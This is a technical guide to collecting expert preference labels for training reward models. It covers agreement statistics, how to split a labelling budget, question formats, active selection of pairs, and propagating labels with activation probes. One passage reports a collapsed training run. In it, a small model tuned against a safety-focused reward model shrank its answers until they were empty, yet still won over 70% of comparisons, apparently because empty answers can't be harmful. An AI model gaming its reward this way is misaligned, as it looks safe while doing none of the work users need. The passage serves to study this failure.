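Raw agreement is the share of items on which two experts give the same label. Some of it is luck, and kappa corrects for this:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the experts would give the same label if each kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them at random. When the software randomises which output appears on the left, each expert picks the left-hand one about half the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Raw agreement of 70% then gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The Novartis chemists reached this kappa in their first pilot.

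The correction matters more when experts accept or reject single outputs, because one verdict can be much more common than the other. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether language models had answered clinical questions correctly. They agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, depending on the model, but the kappas were only 0.56 to 0.66. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was widest for two weak models that got 14% and 17% of their answers right. Two physicians who each rejected 86% of the answers at random would agree 76% of the time.

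In HealthBench, the physicians split on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two judges, so they agreed on almost 78%. But 77% of all their judgements were favourable, and at that rate they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. The same correction therefore gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, similar to the chemists'.

### The agreement ceiling

If the experts' labels contain errors, even a perfect reward model will fail to match some of them. To estimate how many, suppose that the experts share a preference for one output in each pair, and that each expert reports it with probability q and errs independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

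agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

When experts agree 70% of the time, q is (1 + √0.40) / 2, or about 0.82. A reward model that always identified the shared preference would therefore match one expert's labels only 82% of the time, which is the agreement ceiling. When choices are evenly split, the number under the square root is kappa.

A majority vote of three experts is more accurate than one expert's judgment. The majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 91%, so a perfect reward model would match it about 91% of the time.

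The ceiling is higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other, because both experts in a pair make errors and a perfect reward model makes none. If a reward model identifies the shared preference with probability s, it matches one expert's label with probability

s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

A reward model that matches 70% of the labels has an s of 0.82, the same as an expert's q, so it judges as well as a single expert. Its match rate is still 12 points below the ceiling. To judge as well as a majority vote of three experts, it would have to match 76% of one expert's labels. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) uses the term "rater equivalence" for this kind of measure, the number of independent raters needed to equal a model's performance.

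The pilot's margin of error is nine points, so true agreement could be between 61% and 79%, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 88%. A reward model with 73% accuracy might therefore be at the ceiling or as much as 15 points below it.

The derivation also assumes that q is the same for every pair, although some pairs are much harder than others. If all experts agree on 40% of the pairs, and the other 60% are so close that each expert effectively tosses a coin, agreement is again 70% (40% plus half of 60%). But no reward model can predict a coin toss, so the ceiling is also 70%. A majority vote wouldn't help with those pairs either. With independent errors and a mixture of easy and hard pairs, 70% agreement is compatible with any ceiling from 70% to 82%, and the formula gives the top of that range.

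### Three labels on one pair, or one label on each of three

The same model can help developers decide how to allocate training labels. Three labels on one pair produce one verdict that is right 91% of the time, while one label on each of three pairs produces three verdicts that are each right 82% of the time. We can compare these options in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle which of two outputs is better when both are equally likely to be. A single label from an expert with a q of 0.82 supplies 0.31 bits, so three labels on different pairs supply 0.93. Three labels on the same pair supply 0.64, even if the developers keep the vote count. Spreading the labels yields about 45% more information and lets the reward model train on three times as many pairs.

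*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reports a similar result for classifiers trained on crowd workers' labels. Its theory favours one label per item when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, which corresponds to 71% agreement. In the experiments, single labels were best even when workers were much less accurate. In one simulation with 50,000 images, only about a fifth of the workers were reliable and the rest guessed.

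That result depended on an algorithm that estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions. With a more conventional method, going from one label per image to five improved the classifier. The theory also assumes that new items cost nothing, which suits a generative model because it can produce as many outputs as needed. The result is less certain to hold for a few hundred labels, because a poor reward model can't reliably identify a poor labeller.

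More recent evidence also favours spreading labels out. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels to test how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel. A second label on the same item improved the predictions about a third as much as the first. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed number of labels across more items beat concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

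Studies that use labels to rank finished models, rather than to train them, disagree about whether to collect more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that judging n documents once gave more stable rankings than judging half as many twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations based on seven datasets that using fewer items with more ratings each, sometimes as many as 100, could make comparisons between two models more reproducible. A project with three experts can't collect 100 ratings per item, so the first result is probably more relevant to it.

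For most projects of this size, it makes sense to repeat labels in the pilot and label each training pair once. When developers have several labels on a pair, they should usually keep them all, though *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that the standard practice is to reduce them to a majority vote. If developers keep all three labels from a two-to-one split, the best-fitting score difference under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.69, which predicts that two experts in three will prefer the winner. A majority vote would record the split as unanimous, so a larger difference would always fit better, and training would push the scores apart on pairs where the experts disagreed.

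### When experts want different things

All of this arithmetic assumes that the experts share one preference and depart from it only by mistake. The repeated pairs in the pilot can test that assumption. If it holds, an expert judging a pair for the second time is no different from a second expert, so experts should agree with themselves about as often as with each other. If they agree with themselves more often, they probably have stable preferences of their own. If each of them reports that personal preference with independent errors, then

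κ between experts = κ with oneself × (2t − 1)

where t is the share of pairs on which two experts' personal preferences coincide. The chemists in the first Novartis pilot had a kappa of 0.60 with themselves and 0.40 with one another, which gives a t of 0.83. On this estimate, two chemists really did prefer different molecules in about one pair in six, and the rest of their disagreement was inconsistency. Experts who remember their earlier answers will inflate the first kappa and make their differences look more stable than they are.

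In some fields, inconsistency may be the larger problem. Borgohain and Mariathas cite studies of breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement fell to 48% for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. When the same pathologists looked at such cases again, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. (The formulas above don't apply here, because the pathologists had more than two diagnoses to choose from.)

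The HealthBench data can't separate the two causes, because no physician judged the same case twice. A physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, so few physicians were consistently lenient or strict. But two physicians can be equally strict on average and still want different things in particular cases. The physician's identity and the criterion together left about 82% of the variation unexplained, which could come from stable differences of this kind, inconsistency or both.

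Breast imaging provides the clearest example of a difference in taste. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning Reconstruction for High-Quality T2-Weighted Breast Magnetic Resonance* (Allen, Henze Bancroft and colleagues, 2023) tested software that removes noise from MRI scans and sharpens them. Two experienced breast radiologists compared three versions of each of 54 patients' scans: standard, high-resolution, and high-resolution with processing. One preferred the processed version in 50 cases. The other never preferred it, choosing the unprocessed high-resolution scan 31 times and the standard one 23 times, and commented that the processed images "looked too sharp".

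If we count each choice as for or against the processed version, the two readers agreed in at most four cases out of 54, or 7%. No value of q can explain this, because q² + (1 − q)² is never less than 50%. Their pooled choices contain 50 votes for processing and about as many against, so a reward model trained on them would learn almost nothing about processing, even though each reader was very predictable.

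Even so, the second reader gave the processed images higher scores for quality, so that reader's preferences did not match their scores. Allen and colleagues suggest that familiarity may have contributed, because the first reader had already seen such images in an earlier round. In that round, which used standard scans, four radiologists preferred the processed version in 71 of 76 judgements, so readers can agree about one kind of output and disagree about another from the same software.

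### Radiologists and oncologists

The people who write a document can also have different preferences from those who use it. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, studied the impression, the short summary at the end of a radiology report. They took 200 reports on CT scans from a cancer centre, 50 by each of four radiologists, and had two AI systems write alternative impressions. One was a model fine-tuned on two to five years of those radiologists' earlier reports. The other was GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, given a detailed prompt.

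Ten clinicians chose the impression they preferred for each report without knowing where the three versions came from. The original authors judged their own 50 reports, at least six months after the study period had ended. Three independent radiologists and three oncologists judged 80 reports each. Phadke and colleagues give the differences between the shares of choices, from which the shares themselves follow:

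| Who chose | Original | Custom model | Generic model | Custom minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the reports | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4% | 39.5 points |
| Independent radiologists | 42% | 44% | 14% | 30.0 points |
| Oncologists | 30% | 36% | 34% | 2.1 points |

Both groups of radiologists clearly preferred the custom model to the generic one, while the oncologists showed no significant preference. Length probably explains much of this difference. The generic impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 34 for the custom model and 41 for the originals, and the radiologists rated them as far less concise. The oncologists found the generic impressions slightly clearer, though no more useful.

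The custom model had learned from the authors' own reports, so the authors may partly have been recognising their own style. The independent radiologists' preference was also strong, which suggests that style was not the whole explanation. The first affiliation listed on the paper is Rad AI, which makes the custom model. The oncologists' result comes from only three people. Even if their 240 choices were independent, the 2.1-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so they could have had a modest preference but probably not one as large as the radiologists'.

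The study also measured agreement among the oncologists and among the independent radiologists. For each group, it used 40 reports that two members had judged. It calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and has the same meaning at 0 and 1. For the preferred impression, alpha was 0.29 among the oncologists and 0.03 among the independent radiologists, no better than chance. The radiologists clearly disliked the generic model, but most of their choices were between the original and the custom version, which they liked about equally. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to avoid long impressions, but might learn little else.

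### Whose preference to use

When a pilot shows that experts want different things, the simplest choice is to name one expert as the standard. This gives the most consistent labels, and suits a tool for one person or a department with a recognised authority. But the result may please nobody else. A model tuned to one of the two MRI readers, for example, might not satisfy the other. The expert should be chosen according to how people will use the output. In the radiology study, the radiologists have to sign the impressions and the oncologists have to act on them. Following the radiologists' preferences would probably matter little to the oncologists, who had no clear preference.

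Pooling or averaging experts' labels works well if their disagreement is mostly error, but otherwise the average may represent nobody's view. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. Although the psychiatrists had a 90-minute session to align their standards, differences between the responses accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the scale. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2. When a colleague gave a response a 4, this psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 163 of 170 cases.

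In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist said that a response earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague thought it enough for a response to recommend professional help without claiming to be therapy. An average of about 3 matches neither view. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging is a policy choice, and they doubt that more discussion would resolve the disagreement, because one of the experts would have to give up a defensible position. However, differences in overall strictness lower their agreement figures, and these differences would matter much less if the psychiatrists had compared pairs of responses. Nobody rated a response twice, so some of the remaining variation could come from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own ratings.

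Pooled comparisons also give the most weight to whoever supplies the most labels. A project that pools its labels should therefore set each expert's share deliberately, or the model will mainly learn the preferences of whichever expert had the most time to label.

Training a separate reward model for each expert avoids the compromise but divides the data. With four experts and 800 training labels, each model would have only 200. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the experts differ. The chemists' self-agreement (a kappa of 0.60) limits a personal model to 89%, compared with 82% for a shared one, so personal models could gain at most about seven points and would probably lose more from the smaller datasets. For the two MRI readers, personal models would do much better than a shared one. Developers can also train one model that takes the expert's identity as an input, so that it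 learns what the experts have in common from all the labels, but they still have to decide whose version to use when tuning the generator.

Another option is to ask a narrower question. In the radiology study, alpha among the independent radiologists was 0.67 for conciseness but 0.03 for correctness. The psychiatrists might well have agreed on whether a response said it came from an AI, and the developers could then have decided separately whether it should. The risk of a narrow question is that a model tuned only for conciseness, for example, could learn to leave out findings that matter. Sometimes the experts need more information. HealthBench physicians split on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where the only uncertainty came from medicine itself. Missing information explained only about 3% of the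 variation in disagreement, so supplying it would resolve a small part of the problem.

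## What to ask the experts, and about which outputs

Once a pilot has shown how far the experts agree, the developers have to decide what to ask them and which outputs to show them. Both decisions affect how much the developers learn from an hour of expert time. There is good evidence from human experts on what to ask. The evidence on which outputs to show is conflicting and comes mostly from AI judges and simulated users.

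### What one answer can convey

Experts can pass or fail an output, rate it, compare it with another, rank several outputs, correct one, or write down what a good output must contain. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the table gives the most information one answer can provide.

| Question | Upper limit per answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Differences among the outputs that pass, or among those that fail |
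| Rating from 1 to 5 | 2.3 bits | Differences between outputs with the same rating |
| Comparison of two outputs | 1 bit | Whether either output is good enough |
| Best of four outputs | 2 bits | The order of the other three |
| Ranking of four outputs | 4.6 bits | Whether any of the four is good enough |

These limits assume that the expert makes no errors and that every answer is equally likely, so real answers carry much less information. For example, an expert who is right 82% of the time supplies only about 0.3 bits per comparison. The information in a pass-or-fail label also depends on how often the generator succeeds. In the bone-marrow study, the pathologist accepted 38% of the images, so a verdict could carry up to 0.96 bits. If only one image in 100 had been acceptable, the limit would have been 0.08 bits, because the expert would nearly always have given the same answer. Even when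 most outputs are bad, a comparison can still show which of two is better.

Experts can give more information per report read by ranking several reports than by comparing two. Comparing two reports yields at most one bit, or half a bit per report, while ranking four can yield 1.15 bits per report. A ranking of four implies six comparisons, but they aren't independent labels, since anyone who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Ouyang and colleagues, whose labellers ranked four to nine outputs at a time, found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the implied comparisons together. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for one prompt as a single training example.

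Correcting an output takes longer than judging it, but it gives the model an example of what to produce instead. The original and the corrected draft also form a preference pair in which the correction is almost certainly better. With DPO, the probabilities of the words before the first change cancel out of the loss because both versions share them, so training concentrates on the correction and the text after it. Correction suits reports better than images, since a pathologist can't easily redraw a cell nucleus.

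### Ratings and comparisons from the same experts

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the same experts to rate and compare the same paintings. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed.

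The experts agreed more closely when they compared outputs than when they rated them. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and correlated it with the group's ranking. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings, where 1 means an identical order. One reason for the gap is that the experts used the rating scale differently from one another. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%.

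Differences in strictness don't explain the whole gap. The researchers also used each expert's ratings to infer which painting in a pair the expert preferred, which removes any difference in overall strictness. Agreement on these inferred choices had a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.37 for direct comparisons. A five-point scale is also coarse, so even if an expert spreads 50 paintings evenly over the five scores, 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs will be tied. Coming second may also have raised agreement on the direct comparisons, because the experts had already studied every painting.

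The experts spent about 108 hours in total on the comparisons and about seven on the ratings. One expert's comparisons took a little over seven hours on average and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half altogether and correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from the whole panel's ratings. The two correlations are with different panel rankings, but they suggest that ratings can be a better use of expert time for ranking a fixed set of outputs.

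Training a reward model doesn't require such a complete ranking. Most of the extra time was spent showing each painting in about 24 pairs, and a project that uses each output once would avoid this. Dividing the total hours by the number of screens gives about 34 seconds to rate a painting on all five qualities and 42 seconds to compare a pair. At those speeds, an expert could give almost as many comparisons as ratings in an hour.

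Ratings also provide a fixed scale, which comparisons lack. For each quality in each category, Zhao and colleagues chose three to six paintings whose ratings varied least between experts. They used these paintings to fix the scale and comparisons to determine the order. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores then differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without the reference paintings. DPO and best-of-N need only the order, but a project needs a fixed scale to reject outputs below a minimum standard or report how many are usable.

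### Splitting a budget between two questions

Comparisons also don't measure how far an output is from the correct answer, when there is one. Suppose two models measure a tumour at 14 and 20 millimetres, and a radiologist says the first is closer. The true size must be below 17 millimetres, but it could be 13 or 8. If both models tend to overestimate, comparing their answers will never show by how much.

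Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, analysed how to divide a budget in this situation. A judge can say which of two AI answers is closer to the truth, at a cost of 1, or supply the true answer at a higher cost, ρ. The true answer also settles the comparison, so the judge doesn't have to make it separately. The budget B limits the number of each:

ρ × direct labels + comparisons ≤ B

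If a direct label costs five times as much as a comparison, a project that can afford 600 comparisons could instead buy 120 direct labels, or 60 direct labels and 300 comparisons. Dong and colleagues proved that without direct labels the estimate doesn't converge on the truth, however many comparisons the project buys. The value of adding comparisons depends on how much they reduce the remaining uncertainty for their price. Dong and colleagues' method uses an initial set of direct labels to learn which items need a direct label rather than a comparison.

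The researchers aimed to estimate a statistic precisely, not to tune a generative model. In their test on real data, they estimated how hedging relates to politeness in online requests. They derived the comparisons by calculating which AI model's politeness score was closer to a human score, rather than by asking people to compare. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people's errors would affect the best mix of comparisons and direct answers. But the basic limitation of comparisons still applies, and an expert project where facts such as tumour size matter should spend some of its budget on direct answers.

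The best question can also change as a project progresses. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to find the best few items in a large pool, as developers do when picking training examples or choosing between versions of a model. Early on, random comparisons waste effort because many involve two poor items. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can sort the pool roughly, and comparisons can then separate the leading candidates. The two kinds of answer also reinforce each other. If A has beaten B in a comparison, a later thumbs-up for B raises the estimate for A, even though nobody rated A.

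Goldberger and Rudi warn against choosing questions by a rule that rewards any reduction in uncertainty, a mistake they made themselves. Such a rule favours ratings over comparisons because only ratings reveal the average quality of the pool, but knowing that average doesn't help to find the best items. Their corrected method beat the few existing alternatives, though only in simulation.

### Criteria written by experts

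An expert can write down what makes an output good instead of judging more outputs. The developers give each criterion a weight, a model checks which criteria an output meets, and the reward is the sum of their weights. HealthBench scores medical answers this way, using criteria that physicians wrote.

For a radiology impression, the expert might give 5 points for naming the correct side of the body, 4 for stating the size of the lesion and 1 for staying under 40 words, and subtract 8 for a finding the scan doesn't support. A short draft with the correct side and size but an invented finding would score 5 + 4 + 1 − 8 = 2. A short draft with the correct side that omits the size but invents nothing would score 6. If the expert prefers the first draft, the developers can see which weight to change, which they couldn't do with a reward model trained only on comparisons.

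A checking model can apply a written list to any number of outputs, but the list can't reward anything the expert forgot to include. Some expert preferences are also hard to put into words, including most of what the trained readers disliked in machine-written passages. If the checking model misreads a report, the mistake becomes part of the proxy error, and tuning can exploit it.

Comparisons can help set the weights. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, analysed reward models that score each output by a weighted sum of its features. These models need more labels when there are more features. A language model's internal representation typically has thousands of features. With ten criteria as the features instead, a few hundred comparisons could determine each weight much more precisely, provided that the criteria cover what the experts care about.

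In the painting study, the advantage of comparisons was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, even though every quality had a written definition for each score. This suggests that experts can check concrete requirements one output at a time and save comparisons for qualities they recognise but can't define.

### How active selection works

Once the developers have decided what to ask the experts, they choose which outputs to ask about. The simplest method is to choose at random. In active selection, they instead try to predict which labels will be most useful. The generator first produces a pool of unlabelled outputs, and the reward model scores them and estimates the uncertainty of each score. A selection rule picks a batch for the experts to label, the developers retrain the reward model on the new labels, and the process repeats.

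One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several versions of the reward model and measure how much their scores differ. Melikidze and colleagues did this with less compute by putting several small scoring networks on top of one large network that they left unchanged. They used the average score as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty.

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks pairs for which the reward model gives each output close to a 50% chance of being preferred. The model may predict this because it hasn't yet learned what the experts prefer, in which case a label helps, or because it has learned that they are evenly split, in which case a label is wasted.

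Expected information separates these cases. If p is the probability that one version of the reward model gives to A winning, and H(p) is the uncertainty of that prediction in bits, then

expected information = H(average p) − average of H(p)

If every version predicts 50%, the expected information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the predictions are all the same. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the expected information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because the expert's answer would help show which versions are wrong. This calculation is only useful if the spread between versions is a good guide to the reward model's uncertainty, which is doubtful after the first 50 labels.

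Diversity matters because experts label in batches. If the developers score each pair separately and choose the 50 most informative, all 50 may test the same preference, and the first few labels would make the rest redundant. The developers can avoid this by grouping similar outputs and drawing a few pairs from each group. A more formal method, D-optimal design, measures how much information the chosen pairs together provide about all the features. It then picks the pair that would increase this total most, and a pair similar to earlier ones would add little.

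*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to image style. Each question showed a user four images and asked for the favourite. The differences between the images determine what the answer can reveal. If they differ only in brightness, the answer can't show whether the user prefers medieval or futuristic scenes. The amount of information also depends on the user's tastes. These are unknown at the start, so the method first assumes the user is equally likely to choose any of the four images. It then finds prompts whose images differ in the most useful ways across the whole set of questions.

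### Near-ties or clear winners

Zhao and Jun argue that the best pairs to label are those whose winner is still in doubt. Their rule takes the estimated difference in score and the range that probably contains the true difference, then measures how much that range would have to shrink to exclude zero. The table applies this rule to three invented pairs.

| Estimated difference | Probable range | Amount left to resolve |
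|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | None |
| 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.05 |

A rule based on the widest range would select the pair with a difference of 2.0, although its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would select the pair with a difference of 0.1, although there is little left to learn about it. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the pair with a difference of 0.2.

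In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can save many labels. If there are 100 separate features and one affects preferences a tenth as strongly as the others, choosing by width alone would need about 10,000 labels to get the direction of every preference right, while their rule would need about 200. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic terms.

The rule was tested on Anthropic HH, an existing set of human comparisons of AI answers. The language model was kept fixed and only a final scoring layer was trained, with 50 new labels in each batch. On average over 50 runs, scoring layers trained using the rule predicted the remaining labels more accurately than those trained using random choice or four other methods. They also chose better answers in a best-of-8 test, according to two AI judges, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

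In this experiment, D-optimal design did well at first but then improved more slowly, whereas uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later. A project with a small labeling budget might therefore do better with diverse pairs than with pairs on which the reward model is uncertain.

The theory also assumes that a judge can label the same pair repeatedly and give an independent answer each time. A simulation with 100 pairs used 10,048 and 20,000 labels, an average of at least 100 per pair, which no expert could supply. When two outputs are equally good, further labels will mostly reflect chance or personal taste.

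Melikidze and colleagues conclude almost the opposite and recommend pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. They generated answers to each prompt with 30 language models from 12 families, chose one pair per prompt and had an AI judge pick the better answer. They then used the labelled pairs to tune a model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

Tuning on random pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning on pairs selected by the two rules that favored large differences raised it by 0.127 and 0.120, and 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs were enough to beat 60,000 random ones. The advantage was smaller for the reward model. Random pairs raised its benchmark score by 0.278, compared with 0.312 and 0.339 for the two rules, and it took about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set of pairs chosen without active selection.

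They also tested double Thompson sampling, which Dwaracherla, Van Roy and colleagues had adapted to reward-model training in 2024. It randomly draws two sets of plausible scores and compares the top answer from each. The method found good answers but did worse than random choice, with gains of 0.023 for the tuned model and 0.224 for the reward model. Comparing two strong answers evidently gave the tuned model too little contrast to learn from.

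The largest gain from DPO, 0.137, came from a method that used no judge. It paired answers from a very small model and a much larger one in the same family, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. These pairs were much less useful for training a reward model, where the gain was 0.100. Experts shouldn't spend their time confirming that a good report is better than a broken one, because a label that developers can predict with 95% confidence provides at most 0.29 bits of information. Such pairs may still be useful for DPO, but developers can often build them without an expert.

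Zhao and Jun wanted to predict the winner of every pair, which makes pairs whose winner is uncertain valuable. Melikidze and colleagues mainly wanted to improve a generator, and DPO learned more from clear examples of good and bad answers. Their results also depended on the tuning method, as random pairs did much better with two alternatives to DPO, but only when there were many pairs.

### When random choice did as well

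The strongest evidence against active selection comes from Oh and colleagues, who tested it during repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the model being tuned generated new answers, an AI judge labelled some pairs of these answers, and the researchers updated the model. The active version first picked the prompts for which the model's answers were most uncertain. It then chose the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, the score that DPO derives from how far tuning has changed each answer's probability.

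Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs. In the tests with GPT-5, the most capable judge, a model tuned on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for one tuned on actively selected pairs. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as judge on a harmlessness task, one model's win rate was 85% with random pairs and 66% with active selection. Several other comparisons were nearly equal, and active selection was ahead in a few.

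Active selection also took 20 times as long per round (181 seconds compared with 9). This matters when an AI judge can label a pair almost instantly, but much less when a radiologist needs several minutes, because saving even one expert label would justify three minutes of computing. For a project with human experts, the lack of improvement in quality is a more serious problem than the delay.

Oh and colleagues also followed one of the collapsed runs step by step, in which they trained the small model Gemma-2B to score well on a safety-focused reward model. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. The reward model apparently gave empty answers higher scores because they can't be harmful.

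Active selection did prevent some collapses. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 benchmark points with random pairs but gained 0.06 with active selection. With a weaker judge, it lost 12.35 points with random pairs and 0.39 with active selection. Oh and colleagues therefore suggest that active selection may help stabilise fragile models.

Their results on general instructions weaken that case. With the weaker judge, another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, lost an average of 9.42 points with active selection and gained 1.11 with random pairs. Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with both methods under a different judge. Each average covers only three runs, which is too few to show which method collapses less often. A single collapse could account for most of the loss. For example, one run that lost 31 points and two that gained slightly would produce roughly Llama's average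 of −9.42 and standard deviation of 18.90.

### What may explain the conflicting results

The table compares the four studies of active selection.

| Study | Pairs or sets it favours | Where the outputs came from | Number of labels | Who judged | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schacht and colleagues | Images that differ in informative ways | Prompts designed for the purpose | 60 to 300 | Simulated users | Better, especially with few labels |
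| Zhao and Jun | Winner still in doubt | An existing set of pairs | Batches of 50 | General human raters, in earlier data | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large predicted difference | 30 language models | Up to 60,000 in the main test | An AI model | Much better with DPO |
| Oh and colleagues | Uncertain prompts, then large implied difference | The model being tuned | Rounds on sets of 10,000 pairs | AI models | No consistent gain |

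The source of the outputs may matter most. A pool from 30 models of very different quality contains many clear contrasts for a selection rule to find. Answers from a single model tend to be similar in quality, so even the best and worst may not differ much. Oh and colleagues think such a fresh pool is already informative enough for random choice to work well. Most expert projects also tune one generator on its own outputs, as theirs did.

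The two teams that looked for large differences also measured them in different ways. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model, whereas Oh and colleagues used the implied reward of the model they were tuning. A large implied difference means that this model already ranks the pair confidently, so DPO makes only a small update if the judge agrees. With a difference of 3, that update has less than a tenth of the weight it would have for a pair with no difference. Oh and colleagues' rule may therefore have selected many pairs from which the model had little left to learn.

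Pretraining could also explain some of the conflict. Oh and colleagues argue that modern language models need so little steering that almost any reasonable sample of pairs works. Active selection may help more in a specialised field where the generator rarely succeeds. If only 5% of its images are acceptable, a pass-or-fail label on a random image carries at most 0.29 bits of information. If the reward model can find a batch in which 20% are acceptable, the limit rises to 0.72 bits. None of the four studies tested this situation.

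Only Schacht and colleagues worked throughout with the number of labels that a small expert project can collect. In their main test, GPT-4.1-mini simulated users with ten different tastes, such as watercolour or film noir. After learning from 60 to 300 answers, the method correctly predicted about 60% of new choices among four images, compared with 25% for guessing. When questions were chosen at random, accuracy fell as the number of answers decreased. In another experiment, the simulated users' preferences followed exactly the kind of formula the method assumes, but real people's preferences may not.

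None of these studies had domain experts label pairs chosen by a selection rule. Zhao, Lin and colleagues did use painting specialists, but they tested kinds of question, not ways of choosing pictures. The Novartis chemists did label pairs that their reward model was uncertain about, but the published learning curves don't compare those pairs with random ones. This matters because an AI judge can answer consistently when two outputs are nearly tied, while experts may disagree with each other or change their minds. A rule that picks uncertain pairs could therefore work in a simulation but waste a radiologist's time on pairs whose labels are close to random.

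For a project with a few hundred labels, the evidence doesn't justify a complicated selection rule. Choosing pairs at random, with some control over variety, is safer. The developers can remove near-duplicates and make sure that every important kind of case appears, such as rare tumours and normal scans. They can also leave out pairs in which both outputs are unusable, as the chemists requested. If they try active selection, they should first set aside a random sample of pairs for measurement, because both the experts and the reward model would look less reliable than they are on a batch chosen for its near-ties.

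## Adding labels made by models

A generator can produce 50,000 pairs of outputs in the time experts need to label a few hundred. Developers can have an AI model label the rest in place of the experts, and the resulting judgements are called model-made labels. They can either train a small labeller on the expert labels and apply it to the unlabelled pairs, which is called label propagation, or ask a general AI model to judge the pairs.

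A propagated label contains no new information about the experts, because the model that produces it learned about them only from their labels. Propagated labels can still help, since training on 50,000 pairs exposes the generator to a much wider range of outputs than training on 500. Using a general AI model as the labeller adds outside knowledge, but also that model's own preferences.

### Turning 500 labels into 50,000

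Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, tested a labeller that takes less than a minute to train. The method has four steps:

1. Run the two answers in each labelled pair through the language model. Record the activations (the numbers the model computes internally) at the last word of each answer, in layers around the middle of the network.
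2. Train a linear probe on these activations. The probe calculates f(h) = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations and w and b are fitted so that preferred answers score high and rejected ones low.
3. Score both answers in every unlabelled pair and label the higher-scoring one as preferred.
4. Tune the language model on up to 50,000 of these pairs, using DPO or a similar method.

The language model stays fixed while the probe trains, so 500 labelled pairs only have to determine one weight per activation. This works because preferred and rejected answers produce somewhat different activations, even in models with no preference training. When the researchers asked a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to judge pairs in words, it did no better than chance. A probe on the same model's activations was right 58% to 75% of the time, depending on the dataset.

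The probes were least accurate on Anthropic HH, the set of human comparisons that Zhao and Jun also used, matching 58% to 62% of the labels. Annotators reportedly agree on about 63% of these pairs, so Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that the probes are close to the highest possible accuracy. But with 63% agreement between annotators, the highest possible accuracy could be up to about 75%, so the probes may have had room to improve.

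To measure the benefit, the researchers used the same 500 labels to train two versions of each language model. They trained one directly on the labelled pairs with DPO and the other on 50,000 pairs labelled by the probe. An AI judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, then compared the two versions' answers to 500 prompts, with ties allowed.

| Model | Probe version preferred | Direct version preferred | Difference |
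|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 28.6% | 18.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 30.2% | 11.0 points |
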